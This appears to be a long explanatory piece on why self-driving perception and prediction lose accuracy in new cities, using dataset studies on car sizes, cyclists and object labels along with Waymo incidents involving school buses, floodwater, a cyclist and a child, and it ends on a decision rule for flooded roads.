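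A detector trained on Waymo data scored 85.3 on fully visible cars within 30 metres in Waymo's recordings, while one trained on KITTI scored 11.9. The drop was nearly as large in the reverse test, where a detector trained on KITTI scored 82.5 on cars recorded in Germany and one trained on Waymo data scored 13.1.

The detectors had found most of the cars but drawn the boxes inaccurately. When Wang and colleagues lowered the IoU threshold on the German recordings to 0.4 or below, detectors trained elsewhere did about as well as the one trained on KITTI. The boxes were mainly the wrong size, because American cars are larger and a detector trained in one country kept predicting sizes close to those it had learned there.

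*Revisiting Cross-Domain Problem for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) lists the average car dimensions in each dataset. The average KITTI car is 3.89 metres long, 1.62 wide and 1.53 high, while the average Waymo car is 4.80 metres long, 2.11 wide and 1.79 high. A box of average Waymo size therefore has nearly twice the volume of an average KITTI car. Even if a detector places that box so that the whole car fits inside, the IoU is only 9.64 ÷ 18.13, or 0.53, and the detection counts as a failure.

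A lidar's pulses reach only the sides of a car that face it, so the detector has to estimate the rest of the car from those in its training data. An error of 0.9 metres in length will not usually make the planner miss a car, but it can put the car's far end in the wrong place. This matters when the planner has to determine whether the self-driving car can pull in behind it.

To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues gave each detected car its true dimensions without changing its position or heading. They also tried a correction that an operator could use in practice. They added the difference in average car size between the two countries to the dimensions of every labelled car in the original recordings, stretched or shrank the lidar points inside each box to match, and trained the detector further on the altered scenes. This method needs no labelled recordings from the new country, since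 the averages could come from vehicle offices or sales websites.

| 3D AP on fully visible cars within 30 metres | Trained on KITTI, tested on Waymo | Trained on Waymo, tested on KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Further training with corrected average size | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| True size given to each detected car | 77.1 | 78.2 |
| Trained on the dataset used for the test | 85.3 | 82.5 |

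Using true sizes closed about nine-tenths of the gap in both directions. This may slightly overstate the role of size, since a locally trained detector would probably also improve if given each car's exact dimensions. The practical correction closed only a little over half of the gap. An average can shift all the boxes in the right direction, but it doesn't show whether a particular car is a small hatchback or a pickup truck.

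A simpler version, which adjusted the detector's output by the average size difference without further training, reduced the score on KITTI from 13.1 to 3.9. The detector had already made its boxes slightly smaller for the smaller cars, so applying the full difference made them too small.

### How much of the gap comes from the sensors?

Moving from KITTI to Waymo changes the sensors as well as the country. KITTI's car carried one lidar with 64 beams, and Waymo's carried five lidars. *GBlobs* (2025) attributes poor transfer between datasets partly to these differences, since each arrangement of beams produces a different pattern of points on an object. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that changing the sensor layout creates a domain gap even within one region.

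One of the other datasets that Wang and colleagues used gives a rough check. The ride-hailing company Lyft recorded it in Palo Alto, California, with lidars unlike Waymo's. On Waymo's recordings, a detector trained on Lyft's scored 64.7, about 21 points below the one trained on Waymo's own. The detector trained on KITTI, from Germany, was 73 points below. New sensors and new American streets together therefore lowered the score far less than the move from Germany did. Some of the remaining difference may again come from the amount of training data, since KITTI has 3,712 training images and Lyft's dataset has 12,599.

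When an operator sends its existing cars to a new city, the sensors stay the same, and drivers in San Francisco and Phoenix buy many of the same car models. The 7-point vehicle gap in the Waymo experiment is therefore a better guide to such a move than the 73-point gap between Germany and the United States. The 73-point gap is more relevant to a company that enters a new continent or reuses data from a different vehicle.

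Better detector designs had not removed the problem by 2024. Zhang and colleagues tested three later detectors, PV-RCNN, SECOND-IoU and TransFusion-L. On KITTI's easiest cars, they scored between 82.6 and 91.2 when trained on KITTI, but only between 25.1 and 35.3 when trained on Waymo data. The detectors had the most trouble with the cars' width, which is also the dimension that differs most between the two datasets, by 30%. Adding camera images to TransFusion made transfer to KITTI from nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, worse, though the very different shapes of the two datasets' images may have contributed.

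### Finding an object and naming it

Wang and colleagues tested only the detection of cars, so their experiment could not show whether a detector confuses one type of road user with another. Nair, Tokas and colleagues (2024) studied this confusion in *Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation*, using software that outlines each object in a photograph pixel by pixel and labels it.

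Researchers took models that other developers had trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs from Germany and neighbouring countries, and tested them on 10,547 images from six continents in another collection, Mapillary Vistas. For each real object, they recorded the IoU (the area of overlap divided by the total area covered) between its true outline and the model's best outline of the same type. A missed object scored 0, as did a bus outlined perfectly but labelled "car".

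To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers then merged types that the models often confused. Cars, buses and trucks became one group, bicycles and motorcycles another, and riders and other people a third. Labelling a bus as a car no longer counted as an error, so the detection was scored on its outline. Any remaining difference between continents came mainly from errors in finding and outlining objects, though confusion between the groups could still contribute.

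The results below are for Swin-L, one of the six models, in the two continents where the contrast was sharpest.

| Average IoU | Europe | Europe, types merged | Africa | Africa, types merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Truck | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Motorcycle | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Rider | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Bicycle | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
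| Car | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Person | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Naming errors explain nearly all of the difference between Europe and Africa for buses. Many African buses are minibuses, which look like the vans that European labellers may mark as cars. The model outlined African buses almost as well as European ones but gave them the wrong name. Merging removed a little under half of the difference for motorcycles, and less than a third for riders and trucks. The model also found or outlined these objects less accurately in Africa.

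The model's scores for cars and pedestrians changed little from one continent to another. It did slightly better on African bicycles than on European ones, but that result rests on only 24 bicycles. The African part of the collection has 154 images, with 80 buses and 128 motorcycles, so the exact scores for Africa are uncertain.

Naming also mattered more for some models than for others. Nair and colleagues measured how much each score differed from continent to continent, relative to its average. For buses, merging reduced this variation by 90% in Swin-L's outlines but by only 29% in Mask-RCNN's, an older design. In Faster-RCNN, which draws boxes instead of outlines, the variation rose by 32%. Its bus scores had been similar across continents before the merger, and correcting the names then helped more in Africa than in Europe.

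This is consistent with the finding about car sizes. A flat outline in a photograph follows only the visible edges of an object, while a 3D box also has to cover the parts hidden from the sensors. A model can therefore outline a foreign car well and still misjudge its length. Nair and colleagues suggest broader labels, such as "two-wheeler", for models that must work abroad without further training. This would be a drawback for a self-driving car, because its prediction software needs separate labels for bicycles and motorcycles, which can move at very different speeds.

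### Has the gap narrowed?

In tests from 2025 and 2026, detectors still lose a lot of accuracy in new cities, but none of these tests repeats the comparison between San Francisco and the suburbs with a current detector. They use different cities, sensors and scores, so their results don't measure progress since 2019.

*CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct new test of detection between cities. It used nuScenes, whose cars carried the same sensors in Boston and Singapore, and a camera-based detector called StreamPETR. The detector was scored on mean average precision, which averages AP over several types of object. In Boston, it scored 16.45 when trained on both cities and 10.18 when trained on Singapore alone, a loss of 38%. By comparison, the vehicle losses in the Waymo experiment were 14% and 17%.

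That comparison does not mean the problem has become worse. Removing Boston also cut the training set from 28,130 samples to 12,435, so the amount of data and the cities it covered again changed together. The camera-based detector had to estimate distance without lidar, and its scores were low even when it was trained on data from both cities.

The amount of data may matter less here than it did for Waymo's pedestrians. When Qian and colleagues added artificial pictures in the style of Boston to the Singapore recordings, the score rose to 13.06. With a fifth of the training data, it was still 11.18. But the artificial pictures may have made up for some of the missing recordings, so this is weak evidence about training without them.

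Two other studies suggest that the gap varies by type of object. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) tested models trained on nuScenes on recordings from Paris. Although the Paris recordings came from the same model of lidar, no method did well on every type of object. *RoAD Benchmark* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could name objects from their lidar points across the Waymo, nuScenes and Argoverse 2 datasets. Transfer between datasets was limited for objects other than vehicles.

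Large models that work with both images and text have a similar weakness. *ScenePilot-4K* (2026) describes a model trained on 200,000 samples from China and tested in Europe, the United States, Japan, Korea and other countries. The model still gave good general descriptions of scenes, but its estimates of geometry were more sensitive to the region. Its choice of driving action also worsened more, a decline the study links to local traffic conventions.

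*Urban State Representation for Autonomous Mobility* (2026), a survey of the field, also concludes that detectors lose substantial accuracy between countries. It attributes part of this loss to object size, sensors and street layout, factors that researchers had identified by 2020.

Some tests have found only small effects. In *WILDS* (2020), image-recognition models trained on pictures from New York lost little accuracy on pictures from California, though the paper suggested that harder tasks would measure such shifts better. In *nuScenes* (2019), darkness had a larger effect than location. Detectors trained on data from Boston and Singapore did slightly worse in Singapore than overall, while darkness cut the scores of camera-based detectors by more than half.

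### A new city or just a new street?

Detectors can also lose accuracy within a single city. *UrbanIng-V2X* (2025) tested detectors that combine lidar readings from several cars and from roadside equipment in Ingolstadt, Germany. Their scores fell by 14.0 points at intersections missing from the training data. The dataset covers only three intersections, so one unusual layout could strongly affect that figure.

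Part of the reason may be that models memorise particular places. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) studied systems that turn sensor readings directly into a planned path. They found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM, a standard benchmark for this task, lay within 4 metres of a training scene. They then trained models on a new split of the data that kept the training and test areas apart. When tested on the same scenes, these models scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, than models trained on the usual split.

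Almost all of the difference came from places that the usual training drives had passed. For one system, DiffusionDrive, the difference was 6.9 points at those places and 0.7 elsewhere. Models trained on the usual data split could draw roads that no camera could see. They had apparently memorised the streets, which raised their benchmark scores.

When Poh and colleagues also removed Pittsburgh from the training data, two systems lost about 11 points on Pittsburgh scenes and less than one point in other cities. A simple model that uses no sensor data lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so recognizing places cannot explain the whole loss. An earlier study removed the same city and found no drop, but it used a different system and a test that included computer-generated views.

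These experiments measured driving, and nobody knows whether object detectors benefit as much from familiar streets. Sun and colleagues took the Waymo dataset's final test scenes from a separate area, but they compared San Francisco and the suburbs on the validation scenes, for which they describe no such separation. If those scenes overlapped with the training streets, part of the 7-point vehicle gap would reflect unfamiliar streets rather than a different city.

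## Why do cyclists expose gaps in driving data?

Sun and colleagues labelled every cyclist in their recordings but left cyclists out of their comparison of San Francisco with the suburbs. The recordings contained few cyclists, as does most driving data. Cyclists are also harder to detect and predict than cars, so a model needs many examples of them but gets few. If a new city has more cyclists than the training city, or its cyclists ride differently, weaknesses that made little difference in the training city begin to matter.

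### How many cyclists do the datasets contain?

When it was released, the Waymo Open Dataset had 620 cyclist tracks in its lidar recordings. A track is the series of labels for one object throughout a scene.

| Lidar data | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks | 60,000 | 23,000 | 620 |
| Labels | 6.1 million | 2.8 million | 67,000 |

The dataset therefore has almost a hundred vehicles for every cyclist, and fewer than one cyclist per scene on average. The 67,000 labels make the variety look greater than it is. At ten frames a second, each cyclist accounts for about 108 labels, or 11 seconds of riding, and nearly all of a cyclist's labels show the same bicycle and manoeuvre.

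Sun and colleagues noted that their detection method would also work for other types of object, but they gave no figure for how well it found cyclists.

Other datasets have similar limits. Cyclists make up less than 1% of the labels in nuScenes, the dataset from Boston and Singapore, according to Finkbeiner, Buettner and colleagues in *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026). *Argoverse 2* (2023) covers six cities and has enough examples for training and testing on 26 types of object, compared with ten in nuScenes.

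Waymo's later dataset for prediction contains far more cyclists. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from six American cities. At least one cyclist appears in 16% of the scenes, and at least one pedestrian in 57%. The researchers found these scenes by searching a much larger collection for interesting encounters, including those between cyclists and vehicles, so the percentages don't represent ordinary traffic. Earlier prediction tests on nuScenes and the first Argoverse dataset required predictions only for vehicles.

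Some datasets are built just for cyclists, but even a large one can lack variety. The Specialized Cyclist Dataset has 62,297 images but only 30 different cyclists, according to *Objective Bicycle Occlusion Level Classification using a Deformable Parts-Based Model* (2025). The Tsinghua-Daimler Cyclist dataset leaves the hardest cases out of its training labels. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, reports that these labels cover only cyclists who are more than 60 pixels in size and less than 10% hidden, and exclude stationary cyclists. Some datasets, such as LLVIP, label cyclists as pedestrians, according to the survey, so a model trained on those labels cannot learn to tell the two apart.

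### How local proportions change a guess

A model can also learn how common cyclists are, and that expectation may be wrong in the next city. This matters most when the sensor readings are ambiguous. Suppose a car detects a narrow object far ahead, half hidden by a parked van, and the readings are 20 times as likely if the object is a cyclist as they are if it is something else. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines this ratio with how common cyclists are among such objects:

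odds of a cyclist after the reading = odds before the reading × 20

The answer depends heavily on the city, as two invented proportions show.

City A, where 1 in 200 such objects is a cyclist: (1 ÷ 199) × 20 = 20 ÷ 199, a probability of 20 ÷ 219, or about 9%

City B, where 1 in 10 is a cyclist: (1 ÷ 9) × 20 = 20 ÷ 9, a probability of 20 ÷ 29, or about 69%

A model that has learned City A's proportions will give a cyclist probability of about 9% in City B, where the correct figure is 69%. If the planner slows down only for objects that are more likely than not to be cyclists, the car will keep its speed when it should slow. A model moved from City B to City A will classify too many objects as cyclists, and the car will brake for signposts.

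When the evidence is stronger, the local proportions hardly matter. If the readings favour "cyclist" by 10,000 to 1, the probability is 98% in City A and 99.9% in City B. The mismatch therefore does most harm when a cyclist is distant, partly hidden or in the dark. Its effect shrinks as the car gets closer and gathers better readings, but by then the car has less room to brake.

Engineers can raise the probability that the model assigns to cyclists by training it on data with a higher proportion of cyclists than its cars encounter on the road. This makes the model more confident when it detects cyclists in City B but more prone to false alarms in City A, so no single proportion is right for both cities.

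### Why are cyclists hard to detect?

A cyclist is narrow when seen from behind. Suppose a lidar sends pulses 0.2 degrees apart. At 50 metres, neighbouring pulses are about 17 centimetres apart, so a car 2.1 metres wide spans about 12 columns of points. A cyclist 60 centimetres wide spans only 3 or 4, and a post or a pedestrian can produce a similar cluster.

Because cyclists are narrow, errors in position also reduce IoU more for them than for cars. If a detector places a box of the right size 20 centimetres too far to one side, the IoU is 0.83 for a car 2.1 metres wide but 0.5 for the cyclist. The same 20 centimetres can also determine whether the software places a rider inside the bike lane or on its edge.

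Cyclists often disappear behind parked cars, vans and other riders. *Objective Bicycle Occlusion Level Classification* describes an experiment that tested three older families of detectors on cyclists in photographs. The best result from each family was an average precision of about 0.89 out of 1 in easy cases, but this fell as the cases became harder.

Finkbeiner and colleagues tested how well detectors trained on recordings from cars performed in a new setting with many cyclists. They mounted two lidars on a bicycle and recorded streets and bike paths near their university in Munich. They then tested four detectors that other developers had trained on nuScenes, using 86 frames with 1,854 manually checked boxes, 365 of them around cyclists. They counted a detection if its centre was within a set distance of the real object's centre, and averaged the scores over limits from half a metre to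 4 metres.

They also trained each detector further on 941 frames from Munich. Other detectors, trained on data from Waymo, nuScenes and Lyft, had labelled these frames without human correction.

| AP in Munich | Vehicles, before further training | Vehicles, after | Cyclists, before further training | Cyclists, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 68.5 | 81.3 | 48.9 | 74.4 |
| SECOND-MH | 78.6 | 80.7 | 47.0 | 73.5 |
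| TransFusion-L | 78.8 | 83.8 | 58.4 | 77.7 |
| VoxelNeXt | 79.3 | 83.5 | 59.5 | 77.7 |

Before the extra training, every detector scored about 20 points or more lower on cyclists than on vehicles. The new setting may not explain the whole difference, since cyclists may have been harder for these detectors in Boston and Singapore too. The gains from training on local data are better evidence of the setting's effect. Scores rose by 18 to 27 points for cyclists and 2 to 13 for vehicles, so the earlier training had left out far more of what the detectors needed for cyclists.

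The sensors changed as well as the city, and they sat lower than on a car. From that height, poles and bushes looked more like standing people, and the detectors did even worse on pedestrians than on cyclists. A car with its usual sensors would probably lose less accuracy in Munich. The test was also small, with frames from three 15-second recordings at two frames a second. A cyclist who stayed in view could account for about 30 boxes, so all 365 boxes might show little more than a dozen people.

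### Why are cyclists hard to predict?

A cyclist can ride with the cars, pass between them when they stop, then mount the kerb and use a crosswalk. Software that models the cyclist as a vehicle will not predict the move to the crosswalk, while modelling the cyclist as a pedestrian will make it underestimate how far the cyclist can travel in a few seconds.

Ettinger and colleagues measured how much a model needs to know about the surroundings to predict such movements. Their models used one second of observed movement to predict the next eight. A prediction counted as a miss if none of the model's possible paths came close enough to the real one. The miss rate for cyclists was 82% with a model that kept each cyclist's speed and direction constant. It was 60% with a neural network that could output six possible paths but had no information about the surroundings. Adding a map of lanes, road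 edges, crosswalks and stop signs cut the rate to 31%. Adding information about traffic signals and other road users then reduced it only to 29%.

The map therefore helps a great deal, but only if cyclists in a new city use the street much as the riders in the recordings did.

Newer models still have the most trouble with cyclists. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) describes two models tested on the same Waymo dataset. One predicts the path of each road user separately. The other predicts how road users will move in response to one another. It won Waymo's 2025 challenge for predicting interactions, in which a prediction has to be right for everyone involved.

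| Miss rate | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each road user separately | 11.3% | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| Interacting road users together | 28.4% | 36.0% | 49.0% |

Scarcity is at most part of the explanation. Pedestrians are also less common than vehicles in the data, yet the model that predicted paths separately missed least often for them, probably because someone on foot cannot go far in a few seconds. The scoring may also raise the miss rate for cyclists. On average, the best predicted path was about as far from the real one for cyclists (0.69 metres) as for vehicles (0.68 metres). But the test allows smaller errors for slower objects, so an error that is acceptable for a fast car may count as a miss for a bicycle.

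*Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) gives some evidence that the mix of training data matters too. The study added a fallback based on logical rules to several learned prediction models. Where the fallback took effect, it usually reduced errors for cyclists, pedestrians and buses, which appear less often in the data. For vehicles, improvements and losses roughly balanced. The study attributes this difference to the large share of vehicles in the training data, which left the models less reliable on everything else.

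None of these prediction tests used one city for training and another for testing. They show that cyclists are a weak point even in cities included in the training data, but they don't show how much worse the predictions would be in other cities.

### Signals, stop signs and other exceptions

Cyclists can signal a turn with an arm, which makes prediction easier if the software recognises the gesture. In July 2016 Google reported that its cars could do this, according to Fortune (2016). Cyclists often signal well before they turn and then put the hand back on the handlebar, so a system that used only the current frame would lose the information before the turn. Consumerist's *Google Says Its Self-Driving Cars Can Learn Cyclists’ Hand Signals* (2016) quotes Google's explanation that its software remembers earlier signals.

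To make up for missing examples, Google also had more than 100 employees ride bicycles in a circle to train its cars to recognise them, according to Entrepreneur. This can show a bicycle from many angles, but it is less useful for predicting what cyclists will do, since people riding in a circle do not behave like commuters in traffic. The company said that its cars could also steer around people riding against the flow of traffic. A model that assumed everyone follows the direction of the lane would mispredict these riders. Google gave no error rates for any of these abilities, so their reliability at the time is unknown.

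State law also affects how a self-driving car should predict cyclists' behaviour. Idaho lets cyclists treat a stop sign as a yield sign, while many other states require them to stop. A cyclist who approaches a stop sign in Idaho without slowing much may be riding legally, so a model trained there should predict that more riders will roll through. States also set rules for overtaking cyclists, and WGBH (2017) reported that Waymo's cars pass bicycles according to each state's law, usually leaving three feet (about 90 centimetres) and waiting if there is no room.

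Some situations are so rare that no city supplies many examples. Waymo's cars have encountered cyclists carrying stop signs on their backs. The software has to recognise the sign as cargo even though its shape, colour and lettering are correct. A map can help because it shows no stop sign there, but the software also has to allow for temporary signs that are missing from the map. A human driver can tell the sign is cargo because it moves with the bicycle, and a model can learn to use the same clue if its training data includes moving signs.

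Even a very large fleet records few such events. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo dataset of rare situations, an automated search selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the driving it covered. Human reviewers kept about 30% of that selection, which left 0.03% of the driving searched. Intersections, debris and pedestrians account for the largest shares of the final dataset, so unusual cyclists are only part of that 0.03%.

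### The balancing cyclist in Austin

In 2015 a Google test car in Austin, Texas, met a cyclist doing a track stand, which means balancing on a stationary bicycle with both feet on the pedals. Riders of fixed-gear bikes, whose pedals turn whenever the back wheel does, often wait this way at intersections. According to the rider's cycling forum post, which road.cc reproduced, he and the car reached a four-way stop at almost the same moment. The car was slightly ahead and had the right of way, so he balanced and waited for it to go.

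The car stayed still for several seconds and then began to move. The rider rolled forward an inch, and the car stopped. When the car started moving again, he rocked the bike to keep his balance, and it stopped again. He wrote that this went on for about two minutes and that the car never got past the middle of the intersection. Two people inside were laughing and typing on a laptop.

The problem is probably that a small forward movement means different things for different road users. A car that creeps forward at a stop line is usually about to enter the intersection, but a cyclist in a track stand rocks forward and back in place, so each small movement is a poor clue to what the rider will do next. If the software treated each forward movement as a sign that the rider was setting off, the car would stop every time. To get through the intersection, the software would have needed to recognise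 the repeated rocking as waiting.

The encounter may have had little to do with Austin, although Bajekal, in *How A Fixed Gear Bike Can Mess With Google's Self-Driving Cars*, presented it as a problem that the cars met on arriving there. Google was also testing near its headquarters in Mountain View, and neither account shows that the cars handled track stands correctly there. Fixed-gear riders may have been more common on the Austin test routes, or this rider may have been the first to write about such an encounter.

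The story comes from one rider, but Google did not dispute it. A spokeswoman told The Washington Post that it was a good example of the feedback the company wanted from its tests. The rider said he had felt safer with the self-driving car than with one driven by a person. The car had misread him, but it responded by stopping, so everyone was delayed but nobody was hurt.

### A cyclist hidden behind a truck

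On 6 February 2024, a driverless Waymo robotaxi hit a cyclist at 17th and Mississippi Streets in San Francisco. Waymo described the crash in a report published by NHTSA (2024), the federal road-safety regulator. The robotaxi had stopped at a four-way stop, where a delivery truck coming the other way had arrived first and was already crossing. When the robotaxi's turn came, it started straight ahead.

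A cyclist was riding behind the truck, hidden from the robotaxi's sensors. As the robotaxi passed the back of the truck, the cyclist turned sharply left across its path. Waymo says the cyclist had entered the intersection without stopping or yielding. The robotaxi detected the cyclist and braked hard, but could not stop in time to avoid a collision. The cyclist reported minor injuries and damage to the bicycle.

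The report gives the car's speed as 11 miles per hour. If that was its speed before braking, the car needed only about 2 metres to stop once it was braking hard, so the cyclist must have come into view very close to the front of the car. Gizmodo quoted a similar explanation from a Waymo spokesperson, but this is not independent confirmation because both accounts come from Waymo. Police were still investigating the cause, according to the CBS News article *Waymo robotaxi collides with bicyclist in San Francisco's Potrero Hill neighborhood*, and a company's crash report to NHTSA does not establish who was at fault.

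On Waymo's account, the truck hid the cyclist, so a better detector would not have helped until the rider emerged. The car could have avoided the crash only by allowing for someone it could not see. Waiting another second or two, until the space behind the truck was visible, would probably have been enough. But waiting after every passing truck would hold up traffic, so the right amount of caution depends on how often someone is following.

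How often a truck hides a cyclist can differ between cities. A model trained where few people cycle would learn that the space behind a truck is almost always empty, so it might not wait in a city where cyclists are often there. There is no evidence that this happened on 17th Street. Waymo had been driving in San Francisco for years, and a careful human driver who knew the intersection well might also have started across.

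## What else has caught driverless cars out in particular cities?

Between September 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes. Dozens stopped in San Francisco's intersections during a power cut, and one hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The city was rarely the main cause, though most of these problems drew attention in one or two cities. The floods in San Antonio come closest to a local problem, but the whole fleet's software had the same weakness.

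| Case | Form of distribution shift | Where the fault probably lay |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | None: the software changed, not the streets | Planning, and later remote assistance |
| Child in Santa Monica | None shown | Disputed: possibly the choice of speed |
| Flooded roads | Familiar things in different proportions | Planning and weather monitoring |
| Dark traffic lights | Familiar things in different proportions, for one day | Too few remote staff, lost phone signal |
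| Closed freeway lanes | Familiar things look different | Recognising the closure |

None of the five cases is a clear example of concept shift, in which the same scene calls for different driving in different places, as a right turn beside a bike lane does in California and Oregon.

All five cases involved driverless cars. In a car with driver assistance, the person at the wheel has to watch the road and correct the system's mistakes. A robotaxi can only send a question to a remote worker, and this arrangement contributed to the problem in two of the cases.

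### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

A driver in Texas must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and must stay stopped. The signals are flashing red lights and a stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, passing near children who were getting off. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week by then, and the regulator thought similar incidents had very likely happened already.

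Waymo gave its explanation in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have features that stop them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off to clear the path while the bus's stop arm was still out.

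The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known violation followed on 22 September. Waymo found the fault in October and installed a fix in every affected car between 5 and 17 November, so the 3,067 cars recalled in December already had the new software. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

A car should keep out of a bus's way, but it should also wait for a school bus that is loading. According to this explanation, the planner wrongly put the first aim ahead of the second. It could have made that mistake in any city with school buses, not just Atlanta or Austin.

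Most of the known cases come from Austin, partly because the school district there records them. Its buses carry cameras that film passing cars, and the district reports violations to the police, according to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. By 24 November 2025 the district had documented 19 violations, which Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, raised with Waymo on the regulator's behalf. In one of them, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Cities without cameras on their buses could have had just as many violations without recording them.

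Testing in a new city would probably miss such a fault, as a rough calculation shows. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If the figure is 2,000, they meet one every 1,000 miles. They would have met about 14,000 in the seven weeks when the 12 citations occurred, or roughly 1,200 for each citation. In California's 25,000 required test miles, a car would meet about 25 school buses and have about a 98% chance of committing no violation. Even if most violations went unrecorded and the true rate was ten times higher, the chance would still be about 81%.

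The fix did not end the violations. Five of Austin's 19 violations came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that it had updated the software, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars may not have had the update, since Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. But the district's count had reached 23 by late January. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of those nine happened before September, the August release cannot have caused it.

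The immediate cause of one later violation was instead a remote worker's wrong answer. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, gives this preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

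Five other cars passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo moved. Waymo's chief safety officer has said that the company's cars do better around school buses than human drivers, who committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. That total does not establish his claim, because Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos. A fair comparison would use each group's violations per encounter with a school bus.

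The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo refused. A pause during those hours would have prevented most violations while the engineers worked on the software, but Waymo would have lost business in the morning and afternoon.

On 9 November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix was adequate. It said that most of the violations it knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Both statements can be true if the later violations came mainly between December and March. Either way, the fault that Waymo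 described in its recall was probably not the only one.

### A child near a school in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Blad quotes Waymo's statement that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her. The company added that, according to its own peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour.

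The comparison covers only what happened after the child came into view. A careful driver might already have slowed below 17 miles per hour, because other children and a crossing guard were nearby and the SUV blocked the view. NHTSA opened an investigation into how the cars are meant to behave near schools, especially at drop-off and pick-up times.

The car needed more caution rather than better detection, as with the cyclist behind the truck in San Francisco. In any city, it is reasonable to expect that a child may be hidden from view near a school in the morning. Nothing published so far suggests that Santa Monica's streets were unusual.

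### Floodwater in San Antonio, Atlanta and San Francisco

Waymo began carrying passengers in San Antonio in February 2026. In early April, one of its cars, which was empty, became stranded in floodwater there, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (2026). On 20 April a second empty car entered a flooded road, and the water swept it into Salado Creek. The airport recorded 4.42 inches (112 millimetres) of rain that day, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026).

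The second car detected the flood and recognised that it might be too deep to cross, but continued at reduced speed, according to Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026). The road had a 40 mph speed limit, and on faster roads the software could slow the car for such water without stopping it. This was a fault in planning. Slowing down makes sense for a large puddle, but it does not help once the water is deep enough to carry the car away.

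The recall covered 3,791 cars across all of Waymo's cities and included software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have been present for up to four years before San Antonio's storms exposed it. A car in Phoenix or Los Angeles could have made the same mistake, but flooded roads are less common there. This fits the idea that a new city changes how often cars meet a situation. But a car also needs to know something about the place, because water that looks the same can be shallow on a flat street and dangerous where a road dips towards a creek.

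On the day of the accident, Waymo used weather controls and changes to the cars' maps to restrict driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. Its engineers were still working on a permanent software fix when it filed the recall.

This depended on knowing where and when a flood would come. In Atlanta on 20 May, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road and got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood alert, according to Claims Journal (2026). A journalist riding in another Waymo that day reported that it drove through flooded roads several times and then left her stranded. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reported that Waymo paused its service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities.

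A car can also be too cautious. In early May, a Waymo in Austin blocked a lane of North Lamar because of water on the road, while human drivers in the next lane had no trouble getting through, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. The two errors pull against each other. Let *p* be the probability that the water is too deep, *D* the cost of driving into deep water, and *S* the cost of stopping in the road. The car should stop when the expected cost of going on is greater than the cost of stopping:

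*p* × *D* > *S*

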